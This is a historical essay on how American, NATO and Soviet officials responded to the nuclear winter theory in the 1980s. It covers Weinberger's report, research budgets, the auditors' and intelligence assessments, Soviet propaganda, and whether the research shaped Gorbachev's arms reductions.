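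In his preface, he recalled that scientists had identified other global dangers of nuclear war earlier, and that each time the government had concluded its basic policy would remain sound even if the effect proved "very widespread and very severe". If that reasoning is right, no discovery about smoke could have changed the main conclusion, and the pages on scientific uncertainty did little to support it. Uncertainty mattered only for details such as the height at which warheads explode.

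He also treated uncertainty differently depending on the proposal. He considered the science too immature to justify new measures against climatic effects, yet said the possibility of those effects "adds urgency" to buying the weapons and command systems the administration already wanted. He opposed a freeze on nuclear weapons on similar grounds, because it would stop the United States from developing smaller and more accurate ones. He admitted that the arms cuts achievable in the near term would do little to reduce the consequences of a full-scale war. He suggested that even a single layer of missile defence might do more than any cuts Moscow would accept. That claim depended on how many warheads would get through, and he gave no figure.

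Weinberger discussed self-deterrence only as something that might affect the Soviet Union. Some people had argued that the United States could relax its own efforts because fear of a climatic catastrophe would restrain Soviet leaders. He replied that the country could not lower its standards "because of any such hope", since nobody knew what Soviet leaders believed. He did not ask whether an American president might hesitate for the same reason, or what the smoke caused by American warheads would do to the United States. Whatever he privately thought, he had reason not to raise these questions.

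He wrote that American strategy "consciously does not target population", but a warhead fired at a factory or command post in a city could still set the surrounding districts alight. Apart from a footnote, he used the phrase "nuclear winter" only when discussing the Soviet Union, whose scientists he accused of spreading propaganda.

Few readers liked the report. William Cohen, the Republican senator who had led the demand for it, doubted that the Pentagon could have done the evaluation he wanted in 17 pages. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, called it "mostly mush". The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study* reported that Sagan told a congressional hearing on 14 March he would give the report a D, or perhaps a C minus, if a graduate student had written it. He objected that it left out food production and the effects on plants, animals and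 society. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, called Sagan's testimony "a shallow, demagogic policy pronouncement" that did not deserve even an F. Perle rejected Sagan's proposal for a joint American and Soviet research team, and argued that an effective deterrent was the best assurance against nuclear winter.

Perle's argument has some force. A country that prevents nuclear war also prevents nuclear winter, and weakening deterrence to reduce the smoke could make war more likely. But Congress had also asked about targeting and procurement, which would determine how bad a war would be if deterrence failed.

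### The $50 million programme that shrank

Research was the obvious next step if uncertainty was the reason for leaving policy alone. Keyworth had asked for a research plan in February 1984, and a panel of government and university scientists finished it a year later. The *Interagency Research Report for Assessing Climatic Effects of Nuclear War* (1985), issued by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, concluded that nobody could yet accept or reject the hypothesis. The panel gave priority to laboratory and outdoor test fires and to better models of the atmosphere. It hoped to give policymakers, among other things, an estimate of the threshold for significant climate change, on which Sagan's proposals depended.

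The General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, examined the research effort in *Nuclear Winter*, a review of March 1986. Its totals and Weinberger's figures for his own department show how the spending grew, in millions of dollars by fiscal year:

| Fiscal year | Defense Department | All agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 0.4 | not given |
| 1984 | 1.1 | not given |
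| 1985 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1986 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

In 1986 the Energy Department, which ran the weapons laboratories, matched the Pentagon's $2.5 million, and the National Science Foundation paid the remaining $0.5 million. The agencies had to take the money from their existing budgets.

The scientists who drafted the plan had considered asking for as much as $50 million in new money over five years. For 1986 they offered three options: no increase, an extra $4 million or an extra $10.5 million. After a long review by the White House, the Pentagon and other agencies, the government added $2 million and committed no money for later years. According to Burr, the journal Science reported that officials did not want to take more from other programmes and that Keyworth would not press them hard enough. The drafters had also wanted a full-time manager, but the work was instead coordinated by a committee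 that could not move money between projects.

Observing one large fire cost between $400,000 and $1 million, including the aircraft, so the new money would have paid for two to five fires and nothing else. Late in 1986, researchers from the Forest Service, NASA and the Defense Department burned 600 acres of the Angeles National Forest, near Los Angeles. Science Musings (1986), a science column, described how they flew through the smoke to measure its volume and how much sunlight it blocked. Such burns helped check models of smoke plumes. But by then the largest uncertainty was about cities, and some scientists had told the General Accounting Office that forest fires were a poor guide to how a city would burn.

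More money could have narrowed the estimates of how much soot plastics and oil produce when they burn, and how much of it rain removes. The TTAPS scientists later found some of their largest errors in these two areas.

### What the auditors found

Congress was dissatisfied with Weinberger's first report and ordered a second on the same questions, due on 1 March 1986. Burr notes that leading senators found the second report inadequate too, and that it is not publicly available. The best evidence of what the Pentagon was doing by then comes from the auditors, who interviewed many officials.

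The officials knew about the theory but were not planning or considering any action because of it. A member of the Joint Chiefs' planning staff told the General Accounting Office that they had issued no new policy guidance and did not intend to. The official added that target planners counted only immediate blast damage. A White House science official thought policy assessments were four or five years away. Some interviewees doubted that nuclear winter added much to the known horrors of nuclear war.

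The Pentagon had outside studies of the policy questions, one from the Air Force's university and another from Palomar in 1985, but it treated neither as a basis for action. Palomar's analysts warned that moving people from cities to the countryside "would not necessarily enhance long-term prospects for survival", as the Los Angeles Times reported. On civil defence, Weinberger had relayed the Federal Emergency Management Agency's view that any change would be impractical until scientists knew more.

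The auditors recommended no change in nuclear policy. They called nuclear winter a "plausible theory with numerous uncertainties" and urged continued debate about its implications. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Keyworth had led when he dismissed Weinberger's report, complained that even this gave the theory more validity than it deserved. It also asked the auditors to remove the figures showing the larger research budgets. The auditors rejected both the complaint and the request, pointing out that many people inside and outside government already knew the figures.

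### How NATO managed the subject

The theory was more awkward for NATO than for Washington alone because, as Gertler had warned, it could make Europeans doubt the American promise to defend them. Turchetti (2022) argues in *The Frosty Diplomacy of Nuclear Winter* that NATO officials tried to protect the alliance's reputation by avoiding comment on the subject and supporting other research that made the environmental consequences of nuclear war seem less serious.

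Paul Crutzen, whose 1982 paper with John Birks had drawn attention to the smoke, wanted to bring the research into NATO's science programme. The physicist Robert Chabbal secretly blocked his plan. Turchetti attributes this to worry about how the research would affect NATO's role in nuclear deterrence.

Doubters had a more public platform at an international seminar on nuclear war in Erice, Sicily. The physicist Antonino Zichichi joined Teller in questioning the theory, and Turchetti writes that both knew their opinions would influence diplomats. The Pentagon officially endorsed the seminar's conclusions. In Turchetti's view, that endorsement and the prospect of missile defence persuaded NATO officials to end their silence. They discussed nuclear winter in a report on nuclear deterrence, and Lord Carrington, NATO's secretary general, addressed it in a 1986 speech. At the same time, officials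 dropped the subject from NATO-sponsored studies.

Turchetti's account is good evidence that officials considered the subject politically dangerous, but weaker evidence of whether they believed the science. An official who thought the theory was nonsense and one who feared it was true would have had much the same reason to keep it out of NATO's programme, because the publicity would hurt the alliance either way.

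In January 1985 the Royal Society of Canada called nuclear winter a credible and formidable threat. According to the General Accounting Office, the society recommended that the Canadian government immediately consider the military, strategic and social consequences, despite the uncertainties.

### The case for waiting

American officials had two reasonable defences of their caution. One was that arsenals were already becoming less dangerous to the climate. If the American stockpile lost 30 per cent of its warheads and nearly three quarters of its total yield, the yield of the average warhead fell to a little over a third of its former level. The area one explosion destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its yield, so if every warhead had the average yield, the area the whole stockpile could destroy would have fallen by about two thirds.

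That is a substantial reduction, but the United States still had about 23,000 warheads. Weinberger's figures also did not show how many explosions to expect over cities, which SCOPE considered more important than total yield. Greater accuracy explained the smaller warheads, so the trend is weak evidence of whether fear of smoke had lowered the armed forces' opinion of nuclear weapons.

The other defence was that acting on unsettled science would have been rash. Estimates of the smoke still varied enormously, and a hurried change to the war plans might have killed more people. Weinberger pointed out that exploding warheads closer to the ground might set less material on fire, but the additional fallout could do more damage than the smoke avoided.

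This argument is stronger against rebuilding the arsenal than against cheap, reversible steps. Even without being certain that a nuclear winter would follow, planners could have estimated the smoke from each attack option, with a wide margin of error, and shown a president which options carried the greatest risk. They could have done so without scrapping a warhead or announcing anything to the Soviet Union. But, as the official on the Joint Chiefs' planning staff told the General Accounting Office, they counted only the immediate damage from blast.

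The Pentagon later rejected fire models that would have helped it estimate smoke. Harold Brode, a physicist at the Pacific-Sierra Research Corporation, had objected in 1981, long before Eden, to leaving fire out of damage estimates. By the late 1980s he had developed models that could predict fire damage for target planning. Burr writes that military officials discussed the models at length and then rejected them, partly because of the budget. The main reason was that planners could already achieve the damage their orders required by counting blast alone. Brode's models dealt with local destruction rather than climate, but estimating smoke also starts with estimating what would burn.

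Target plans and purchases went on much as before until the late 1980s, when a serious effort began to reduce the number of weapons in American war plans.

### The crop study of 1988

The last government review of the decade dealt with food, which Weinberger had set aside because the climate forecasts were too uncertain. The Department of Agriculture wanted to know whether SCOPE's alarming findings about farming were sound, so a White House committee on radiation research assembled university and government experts in agriculture and meteorology, who simulated the growth of corn and soybeans.

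They avoided much of the dispute over smoke by asking how much cooling a crop could survive, which does not depend on how much of a city would burn. They found a high chance of complete crop failure as far south as 36 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Tennessee, if temperatures fell by 15°C for even one month of the growing season. That drop is in the middle of the range the TTAPS scientists gave in 1990 for a full-scale summer war.

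The group approved of SCOPE's methods but thought that its worst case "may be a gross underestimation" of the effects on people. It thought SCOPE had paid too little attention to the destruction of dams, which would leave large areas without irrigation, and to the loss of the factories and transport that turn crops into meals. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which two years earlier had accused the auditors of taking nuclear winter too seriously, published the review in March 1988. Burr found no sign that the White House publicised it. The review received no notice at the time, though specialists later cited it.

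## How Soviet officials responded, 1983 to 1987

Soviet officials publicized nuclear winter far more than American officials did, mostly to foreign audiences. Yet outsiders saw no more change in Soviet weapons and war plans than in American ones. Western governments had to guess whether Soviet leaders feared nuclear winter or only hoped that Americans would fear it.

### The scientists and their American partners

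The Soviet research grew out of ordinary climate modelling. In 1976 Nikita Moiseyev, a mathematician at the Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre in Moscow, set up a laboratory to model the atmosphere and put Vladimir Aleksandrov in charge. *The Power of Systems* (Rindzevičiūtė 2016), a history based on Russian archives and interviews, reports that Moiseyev sent Aleksandrov to the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado in 1978 to learn to run an American climate model. The centre had instructions to keep him away from its Cray-1 supercomputer, but scientists there let him use it anyway. His machine in Moscow could not display the results, so he filmed the screen with a hand-held camera and posted the cassette home. Moiseyev then flew to Novosibirsk, where specialists recognised a typical Siberian weather system in the simulation.

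Carl Sagan brought this group into the study of nuclear war. Early in 1983 he suggested Soviet participation to Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the academy, and Roald Sagdeev, a leading space scientist. Aleksandrov attended the closed review of TTAPS in Massachusetts that April and reported to Moscow that joining the public conference planned for the autumn was vital for political and scientific reasons. By August he and Georgiy Stenchikov had finished the first three-dimensional simulation. Georgy Golitsyn, who had studied dust storms on Mars at the academy's Institute of Atmospheric Physics, worked on a simpler model with a colleague.

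The public conference opened in Washington on 31 October 1983 before 500 participants and about 100 journalists. Moiseyev and Golitsyn spoke there, while Velikhov chaired a group of about 40 scientists who joined from a Moscow television studio by a 90-minute live satellite link. In December Velikhov and Aleksandrov travelled to Washington for a forum that Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield sponsored. Aleksandrov also testified to a congressional subcommittee and attended a meeting on the subject at the Vatican. Edward Teller, the theory's best-known critic, signed an agreement with Velikhov to share research. Four Livermore scientists visited the Computing Centre under that agreement in August 1984.

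Pulitzer Center's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016) reports that Aleksandrov gave a talk on nuclear winter in Córdoba, Spain, on 31 March 1985, set off for the embassy in Madrid and vanished, leaving a wife and daughter. Moiseyev suggested in a Soviet newspaper that unnamed agencies, presumably Western ones, had removed him. The case remains unsolved, and in il manifesto's *Vladimir Aleksandrov's inconvenient climate predictions*, the historian Giulia Rispoli says there is no concrete evidence against either the CIA or the KGB.

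### What foreigners heard and what citizens heard

In May 1983 Boris Ponomarev, a candidate member of the Politburo, told a large meeting of scientists in Moscow how they could support Soviet policy in their dealings with foreigners. The meeting set up the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace, Against the Nuclear Threat, with Velikhov as chairman. Leon Goure, an analyst under contract to the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, followed the resulting campaign through Soviet newspapers, broadcasts and conference papers. He published his findings in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (1985) and *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (1986).

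Soviet speakers relied most on the 100-megaton attack on cities, the most disputed case in TTAPS. They argued that if such a small war could cause a nuclear winter, the limited nuclear war they accused Washington of planning was impossible. They used the same case against Reagan's missile defences. The military commentator Lev Semeyko wrote in the newspaper Izvestiya in January 1986 that some warheads would always get through, and that relatively few might be enough to freeze the Americans behind the shield. An English-language broadcast that month cited an American scientist's suggestion that lasers in space could cause a nuclear winter by starting fires on the ground. In February the news agency TASS said, again in English, that even conventional weapons might cause one.

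Soviet scientists repeated Sagan's low threshold for nuclear winter, but as of mid-1985 none had publicly endorsed his proposal to cut arsenals to that level.

Soviet citizens heard much less about nuclear winter than foreign audiences did. When an international workshop met in Leningrad in May 1984, TASS covered it at length in English, but the main national newspapers, Pravda and Izvestiya, did not mention it. Izvestiya did print a long article on nuclear winter that July. In the same month, a civil defence journal told instructors that scientists were bringing the truth about nuclear war to the world's public, but that such knowledge "must not morally disarm our people before the aggressor".

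Soviet officials' warnings about nuclear war were sometimes awkward to reconcile with the country's defence preparations. Velikhov had told the senators' forum that protection against nuclear weapons was unrealistic. In April 1984 Radio Moscow's English service took a question about why, in that case, the Soviet Union was still building shelters. Semeyko answered that full protection was impossible, but that citizens expected their government to show concern for their lives. A month earlier the academy's president had warned its members that a nuclear war could make the world uninhabitable, then urged them to develop better defence technology.

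### The American intelligence assessment

In December 1984, American intelligence analysts completed a secret assessment of what Soviet leaders thought of nuclear winter and how they were using it. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Energy Department's intelligence staff coordinated the work. The analysts did not judge whether the theory was correct.

The analysts got most of their information from scientists and diplomats who had met the Soviet researchers, supplemented by foreign media reports. They had also questioned a Soviet scientist who had recently defected and knew the people and institutes involved. These sources were good on the research but poor on the Politburo, and the analysts admitted that the leaders' "private, personal perceptions" were "not known".

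The analysts' main evidence about the leadership came from Velikhov. He said he had personally briefed Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, Defence Minister Dmitrii Ustinov and Nikolai Ogarkov, who had been chief of the General Staff until that September. The analysts believed that leaders had been told about the theory, but had noticed no significant military interest in it. They guessed that the leaders expected a nuclear war to bring some cold and darkness to some regions without ending life on Earth. Such effects would have made little difference to men who had been calling nuclear war an unprecedented disaster for 20 years.

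The analysts expected no changes in Soviet nuclear weapons policy "solely as a result of Nuclear Winter research", because the science was not yet convincing and Soviet leaders could see no response to it in American weapons programmes. The second reason makes the judgment partly circular. Three months later, Weinberger told Congress that the United States could not relax its efforts because nobody knew what Soviet leaders believed. If each government waited for the other to act first, neither would act, however good the science became.

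The analysts also considered what would happen if Soviet leaders came to believe the theory. Soviet strategy relied on striking early and massively, mainly with large missiles carrying many warheads. If the theory was right, such an attack would be suicidal even if most of the warheads exploded in America. The obvious remedy was a smaller attack, but Soviet planners seemed highly sceptical that either side could keep a nuclear war small, so they had no easy alternative. The analysts thought officials would respond by demanding a standard of proof that scientists probably could not meet.

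Geography made the problem worse for the Soviet Union, because prevailing winds would carry American and European smoke there sooner than they would carry Soviet smoke to America. Soviet farming might also suffer more because it was more concentrated and less varied than American farming.

The analysts wrote that leaders who increasingly doubted that anyone would use nuclear weapons might also lose faith in the weapons' political usefulness. This reasoning applied Weinberger's view of deterrence to the Soviet Union. The analysts did not expect the Soviet Union to disarm as a result, but thought it might put more effort into conventional forces, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and genetically engineered biological weapons, which could also destroy their user.

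The analysts may have underestimated how far the General Staff had already taken the environmental effects of nuclear war into account. They knew of no secret Soviet research on nuclear winter and had no access to the studies of the 1970s that senior officers had suppressed. General Danilevich said in 1992 that planners had looked for limited strikes to avoid "global ecological changes", an option the analysts thought Soviet planners would resist. He gave this account after the Cold War, however, and no plan from the time has confirmed it.

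### Looking for signs of real concern

The analysts suggested inferring Soviet leaders' beliefs from their actions. Soviet civil defence planned for about 30 days of basic survival, the period when fallout would be most dangerous. A government that expected the harvest to fail would have to plan for about a year. A large increase in civil defence food stocks might therefore be an early sign that the theory was influencing senior officials, and the assessment described other possible signs.

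| Possible change | What outsiders knew by the end of 1986 |
|---|---|
| Food stocks for a year | No public sign of any effect on civil defence, whose literature ignored nuclear winter |
| A larger research role for the state weather service | Its scientists presented papers from 1984, though rivalry with the Computing Centre could explain this |
| Experiments with large fires | Moiseyev said in October 1984 that they cost too much |
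| Lower yields and better accuracy | The trend had begun before the research |
| Less flammable targets, or non-nuclear warheads for some of them | Target plans were secret |

Stockpiling food would have been the best test of Soviet concern about the climate, because a year's supply for a large population is expensive and has little propaganda value if nobody announces it. Lower weapon yields were a poor test, because better accuracy was already bringing them down. The analysts expected that concern about the climate would only reinforce that trend.

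The absence of visible signs is weaker evidence than it looks, because Goure used only published material and acknowledged that a secret research programme was possible. But the Soviet Union's continuing nuclear build-up was not secret. It went on even after Ogarkov, while still chief of the General Staff, wrote in May 1984 that the build-up on both sides was "senseless" because each could already destroy every important target many times over.

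### Propaganda or science

Weinberger and Goure thought the Soviet government was interested in nuclear winter mainly as propaganda. The handling of one mistake supports their view. In their first simulation, Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had treated dust as if it absorbed light as strongly as smoke does, which greatly exaggerated the cooling. Western scientists pointed this out repeatedly. In 1985 Stenchikov and an East German colleague, P. Carl, published corrected results in English. Over most of the northern hemisphere, the cooling in the first 40 days was 10 to 20°C less than in the first simulation.

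Soviet spokesmen ignored the correction. In a Moscow newspaper in January 1986, Velikhov still predicted that the northern hemisphere would cool by 30 to 50°C. Moiseyev, Stenchikov's superior, also kept to the older figures. They had little to gain by this, since the corrected model still showed drops of 20 to 40°C in parts of North America, Eastern Europe and Siberia. Stenchikov thought these drops would be enough to cause ecological disaster.

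Goure also criticized the Soviet scientists for supplying no data of their own. In November 1983 Sagan had asked them for measurements from Soviet nuclear tests and large forest fires, and for the kinds of war they thought likely, but he received nothing. This is less damning than Goure made it seem, because Aleksandrov could not have given Sagan information that his own government kept from him. Rindzevičiūtė found that the state weather service had access to data from nuclear tests but never shared them with the Computing Centre, and Goure himself pointed out that realistic war plans were military secrets.

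People who worked with the Soviet modellers generally considered them real scientists working under political restrictions. Michael MacCracken of Livermore hosted Aleksandrov at his home and took him to meet his son's class. He also held a brunch where Aleksandrov met local clergy, and a newspaper reported it as a secret talk. Three months later, in Moscow, Aleksandrov introduced MacCracken to an "Uncle Yuri" who wanted to hear about the brunch. MacCracken presumed the man was from the KGB. If he was right, the agency was checking up on Aleksandrov rather than simply trusting him as one of its own.

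The scientists also differed in what they said. When Aleksandrov presented the results at a conference in Helsinki in September 1983, Moiseyev argued that nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence. The audience wanted complete disarmament and disliked this argument, which Ponomarev is very unlikely to have ordered. Moiseyev later changed his mind and argued that nuclear winter was a reason to disarm. At the meeting with the Livermore group in 1984, the climatologist Mikhail Budyko said that the projections needed more research and that Soviet modellers had copied too much from the Americans. That was a meeting of specialists, however, and Soviet newspapers carried no such debate.

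Several of the modellers told Rindzevičiūtė that scientific curiosity and an interest in the project's political implications had drawn them to it. Stenchikov's career supports this account, although people interviewed decades later have reason to give it. He was still studying nuclear winter when he shared an award for the work in 2022, long after the end of the Soviet government that might have wanted propaganda. KAUST's *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022), an announcement by his Saudi university, goes too far in calling the Soviet research independent, since it used an American model and American smoke figures.

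The scientists could be sincere while the government used them. They needed official approval to travel, publish and use computers, and working on a subject that suited the party's foreign policy made that approval easier to get. This explains why a scientist might correct an error in a technical paper but leave the same error uncorrected in the newspapers.

### The claim that the KGB invented nuclear winter

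Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected to the United States in 2000, said that the KGB had created the nuclear winter story to stop NATO from stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany. His account, which appears in Pete Earley's 2008 book about him, *Comrade J*, was based on what colleagues had told him. In 2025, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's pipe dream* repeated the claim as fact but offered no evidence for the KGB's role in the 1980s. It also warned that Russia planned to revive fear of nuclear winter to discourage Western aid to Ukraine.

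The history of the research contradicts Tretyakov's claim that the KGB invented the theory. The research began when a Swedish journal commissioned a paper from Paul Crutzen, who had already studied smoke from burning forests in the Amazon, and the American TTAPS scientists continued it. Ideas and data then passed from the United States to the Soviet Union. Aleksandrov learned climate modelling on an American model and took the TTAPS assumptions home from Massachusetts, which he would not have needed to do if the theory had come from the KGB.

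In 1984, American analysts described an elaborate Soviet propaganda campaign, but traced the research behind it to American ideas, data and models. They had a recent defector to question about that research, and would have had good reason to expose it if the Soviets had invented it.

The dates do not fit well either. The largest West German demonstrations against the missiles took place on 22 October 1983, about a week before Sagan and his colleagues presented their results to the public. The first missiles arrived in November. Crutzen and Birks had published their paper in 1982, but they had not calculated any cooling, and probably few protesters had read it.

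Matt Ridley, a British science writer who sympathises with the claim, quotes an author who calls those who spread the theory dupes of the KGB, but he concedes that Tretyakov's colleagues may have exaggerated their part. Ridley has no doubt that the KGB helped spread the theory. This much smaller claim is plausible, since the party, the academy and TASS promoted the theory openly. The KGB's help would not show whether the theory was true, and the Livermore weapons laboratory had calculated a large cooling without it.

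### Using a finding and believing it

The Soviet campaign about nuclear winter is almost no help in determining whether Soviet leaders believed the theory. They would have sent Velikhov to Washington either way, to frighten Americans out of a first strike if they feared nuclear winter, or out of buying new missiles if they thought the theory was nonsense. Much of the argument over Soviet motives nonetheless assumes that a government that exploits a finding cannot also believe it.

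Soviet leaders' quiet about nuclear winter at home also does not show whether they believed the theory. Those who did had reason to keep it from soldiers and civilians who were supposed to be ready for war, and those who did not had no reason to bring it up.

Moscow also stood to gain from Western fear of nuclear winter, whether or not it shared that fear. Like Gertler, the intelligence analysts saw that this fear could weaken NATO's nuclear threat and increase the importance of conventional forces, where the Soviet side had the advantage. But Moscow would gain less if NATO knew that Soviet leaders were equally afraid. They therefore had a motive to publicise the general danger while showing no sign that it had changed their own plans, and this is roughly how they behaved.

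Soviet officials could also have believed only part of the research. A minister could have expected a large war to ruin the harvest, doubted that 100 megatons would do it, and still approved a speech with that claim in it. On the American side, Weinberger had similarly accepted that smoke could cool the ground and changed nothing. The Soviet record up to 1987 fits a leadership that took the danger somewhat seriously, but not seriously enough to give up weapons for that reason alone, though it fits indifference nearly as well.

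The three men Velikhov said he had briefed soon left the posts that gave them influence. Ogarkov lost his in September 1984, Ustinov died that December, and Gromyko left the foreign ministry in July 1985. Velikhov stayed and became an adviser to the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who later said the research had influenced him.

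## Whether nuclear winter shaped the arms reductions of 1987 to 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, sixteen months after Sagan and his colleagues publicized their results. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the first to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles. In July 1991 he and President George H. W. Bush signed START, which cut long-range weapons. Some of the scientists who worked on nuclear winter believe their research helped bring about these reductions, and they cite Gorbachev's own statements as evidence.

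### Who claims what

Evidence that nuclear winter research added to leaders' fear of nuclear war, as one influence among several, does not establish that the research ended the arms race. A leader could find the research frightening and still sign a treaty for other reasons.

Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University who has studied nuclear winter since 1984, has come close to making the strong claim. In a paper about regional wars, Robock (2007) wrote cautiously that the prospect of worldwide famine "may have been an important factor" in ending the arms race. In a bolder passage, he wrote that the end of the arms race "can be traced back to" the debate that nuclear winter had set off. In the anonymous blog post *Did Nuclear Winter End the Arms Race?*, Sovietologist (2008) quoted the bolder passage and called it one of the least plausible explanations for the end of the Cold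 War. The blogger argued that scientists had been warning about nuclear war since the 1940s and that nobody had shown that nuclear winter influenced Soviet strategy. That is a fair objection to the strong claim, but the weak claim could be true even if no war planner paid attention to nuclear winter.

Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) wrote in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* that the theory "helped to end the nuclear arms race in the 1980s". They relied on Reagan's 1985 remark, a 2000 statement by Gorbachev, and an argument from timing. One of the paper's referees, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, objected that fear of nuclear winter was "not the only reason" the world had avoided nuclear war. Robock wrote in *Response to reviews* that the word "helped" was added to the title at Kmentt's suggestion. Neither referee asked for more evidence about Reagan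 and Gorbachev.

The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2022* (2022) honoured eight people, including Robock, for discovering and publicising nuclear winter. According to the citation, both leaders credited the discovery with helping to end the arms race. Reagan's 1985 remark in favour of missile defence does not support this claim, because the arms race was still going on.

In a Retro Report film, Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who advised Gorbachev's scientists and met Gorbachev, said only that Gorbachev had testified that nuclear winter research increased his concern. The journalist Andrew Revkin told The World that Gorbachev "embraced nuclear winter" while Reagan "talked about it a little bit".

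Historians have mostly dismissed nuclear winter as a political movement, although it influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons and gained an audience in the Soviet Union. In a Boston Review forum, two historians explaining the treaties give it little or no role. Vladislav Zubok stresses Gorbachev's personality and plans for reform, while Lawrence Wittner stresses mass protest.

### Gorbachev's testimony

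The statement that Robock and colleagues quote comes from an interview Gorbachev gave in New York on 5 September 2000. Salon published it two days later as *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000). According to PRI, the interviewer was Mark Hertsgaard, who also worked for the radio programme Living on Earth. Gorbachev by then headed Green Cross International, an environmental organisation. Hertsgaard asked him whether the nuclear danger had grown or shrunk over the past ten years, and whether the environment now needed steps as daring as those he had taken against the arms race.

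Gorbachev answered that both threats were extremely dangerous and that the arms race had greatly damaged the environment. He said that "models made by Russian and American scientists" had shown that nuclear war would bring a nuclear winter "extremely destructive to all life on Earth", and that "the knowledge of that was a great stimulus to us", as "people of honor and morality", "to act in that situation". He then moved directly to economic growth, disappearing species and dying forests.

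This answer supports the weak claim. Gorbachev called the knowledge a great stimulus, so there could have been others, and he named no decision that it had changed. He had been invited to connect nuclear weapons with the environment, and nuclear winter was the obvious way to do so. The answer also flatters him a little, since it suggests he acted from conscience rather than because his country was losing an expensive contest.

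An earlier interview is better evidence that Gorbachev knew about the research when he took office. Zubok quotes a conversation of 23 August 1994 with Yuri Smirnov, a Russian scientist who was writing about the history of the Soviet atomic project. Gorbachev recalled how he felt in 1985 when he received the "button" that controlled Soviet nuclear forces. He said that a thousandth of the accumulated power could have destroyed all living things, and added, "And I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'" Smirnov's subject was the bomb, so Gorbachev had less reason to mention the environment. But he did not say that the report had changed his policy.

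He seems to have remembered how alarming the warnings were better than he remembered the figures. A thousandth of the world's warheads in 1985 would have been about sixty, far fewer than the 500 at the low end of Sagan's range for causing a nuclear winter. No climate model predicted that sixty warheads would kill everything on Earth.

Gorbachev had an adviser who could have told him about nuclear winter. According to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013), Velikhov was leading the Soviet campaign about nuclear winter in 1983 and 1984 and already belonged to Gorbachev's "brain trust".

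Gorbachev later gave great weight to other events too. In *Turning Point at Chernobyl*, Gorbachev (2006) wrote on the twentieth anniversary of the reactor accident that it was "perhaps the main cause" of the Soviet Union's collapse. Why the Soviet Union collapsed is a different question from why he cut nuclear weapons, but his answer suggests that he could give too much weight to whatever cause he was discussing. In a later interview with HuffPost, he conveyed the power of a heavy missile by comparing it to a hundred Chernobyls.

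### What he proposed in 1986

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. According to *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026), the two superpowers would first halve the weapons that could reach each other's territory, remove their medium-range missiles from Europe, and stop nuclear tests. By 1995 all nuclear powers would scrap their tactical weapons. The Soviet embassy bought a full page of The New York Times to print the plan.

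Abolition is the only policy that would keep smoke below the threshold however low the estimate, so the plan fits the idea that nuclear winter had impressed Gorbachev, but its origin fits that idea less well. Zubok attributes the plan to Georgy Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, who prepared it apart from the government's other arms negotiators. They had a strategic reason to favor abolition, because they believed that the United States needed nuclear weapons to achieve its aims around the world and the Soviet Union did not. Abolition would also have left the Soviet Union with the larger army in Europe.

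In October 1986 Gorbachev met Reagan in Reykjavik, Iceland. Without consulting the Pentagon or his allies, Reagan suggested eliminating nuclear weapons by 1996. Gorbachev agreed on condition that Reagan give up testing missile defences in space. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without a deal.

A leader who mainly feared nuclear winter would have had good reason to accept the cuts even if tests of space-based lasers continued, since removing warheads lowers the risk either way. Gorbachev may have expected missile defences to set off a new build-up that would undo the cuts. Even so, he gave priority to the danger of missile defence that weekend and continued to do so until February 1987.

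In these years Gorbachev often spoke about nuclear war in terms close to Sagan's, both publicly and privately, but without mentioning the climate. In May 1986 he told Soviet diplomats that a world war was "the absolute evil" and that nobody could win it. After Chernobyl he told Richard Nixon, who was visiting Moscow, that a country that armed itself without limit would gain nothing over a weaker one, because the weaker one could set off all its warheads on its own soil. He said that would be "suicide for it and a slow killing for the adversary".

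This remark comes closer to the idea of a self-destructive weapon than any other that Zubok quotes from Gorbachev at the time. In it, Gorbachev assumes that nuclear explosions can kill people in a country where no bomb falls. Both smoke and radioactive fallout could do this, but in the months after Chernobyl a Soviet leader was more likely to have fallout in mind.

### When the warheads disappeared

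If the research ended the arms race, the arsenals should have stopped growing after 1983. The table gives the Energy Department's published figures for the American stockpile and Norris and Kristensen's estimates for the Soviet one, both rounded.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union (Russia in 1992) |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 23,300 | 36,000 |
| 1984 | 23,500 | 37,000 |
| 1985 | 23,400 | 39,000 |
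| 1986 | 23,300 | 45,000 |
| 1987 | 23,600 | 43,000 |
| 1988 | 23,200 | 41,000 |
| 1989 | 22,200 | 39,000 |
| 1990 | 21,400 | 37,000 |
| 1991 | 19,000 | 35,000 |
| 1992 | 13,700 | 33,000 |

The American total hardly changed for five years after TTAPS. It then fell by about 9 per cent between 1987 and 1990, and by 36 per cent in the next two years. The Soviet total grew by a quarter in the three years after the research appeared, then began to fall in Gorbachev's second year.

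The Soviet column is less reliable. It drops by exactly 2,000 a year from 1986, which suggests a straight-line estimate rather than a count. Von Hippel puts the combined peak in 1986 at about 60,000 warheads, which would make the Soviet share closer to 37,000 than 45,000.

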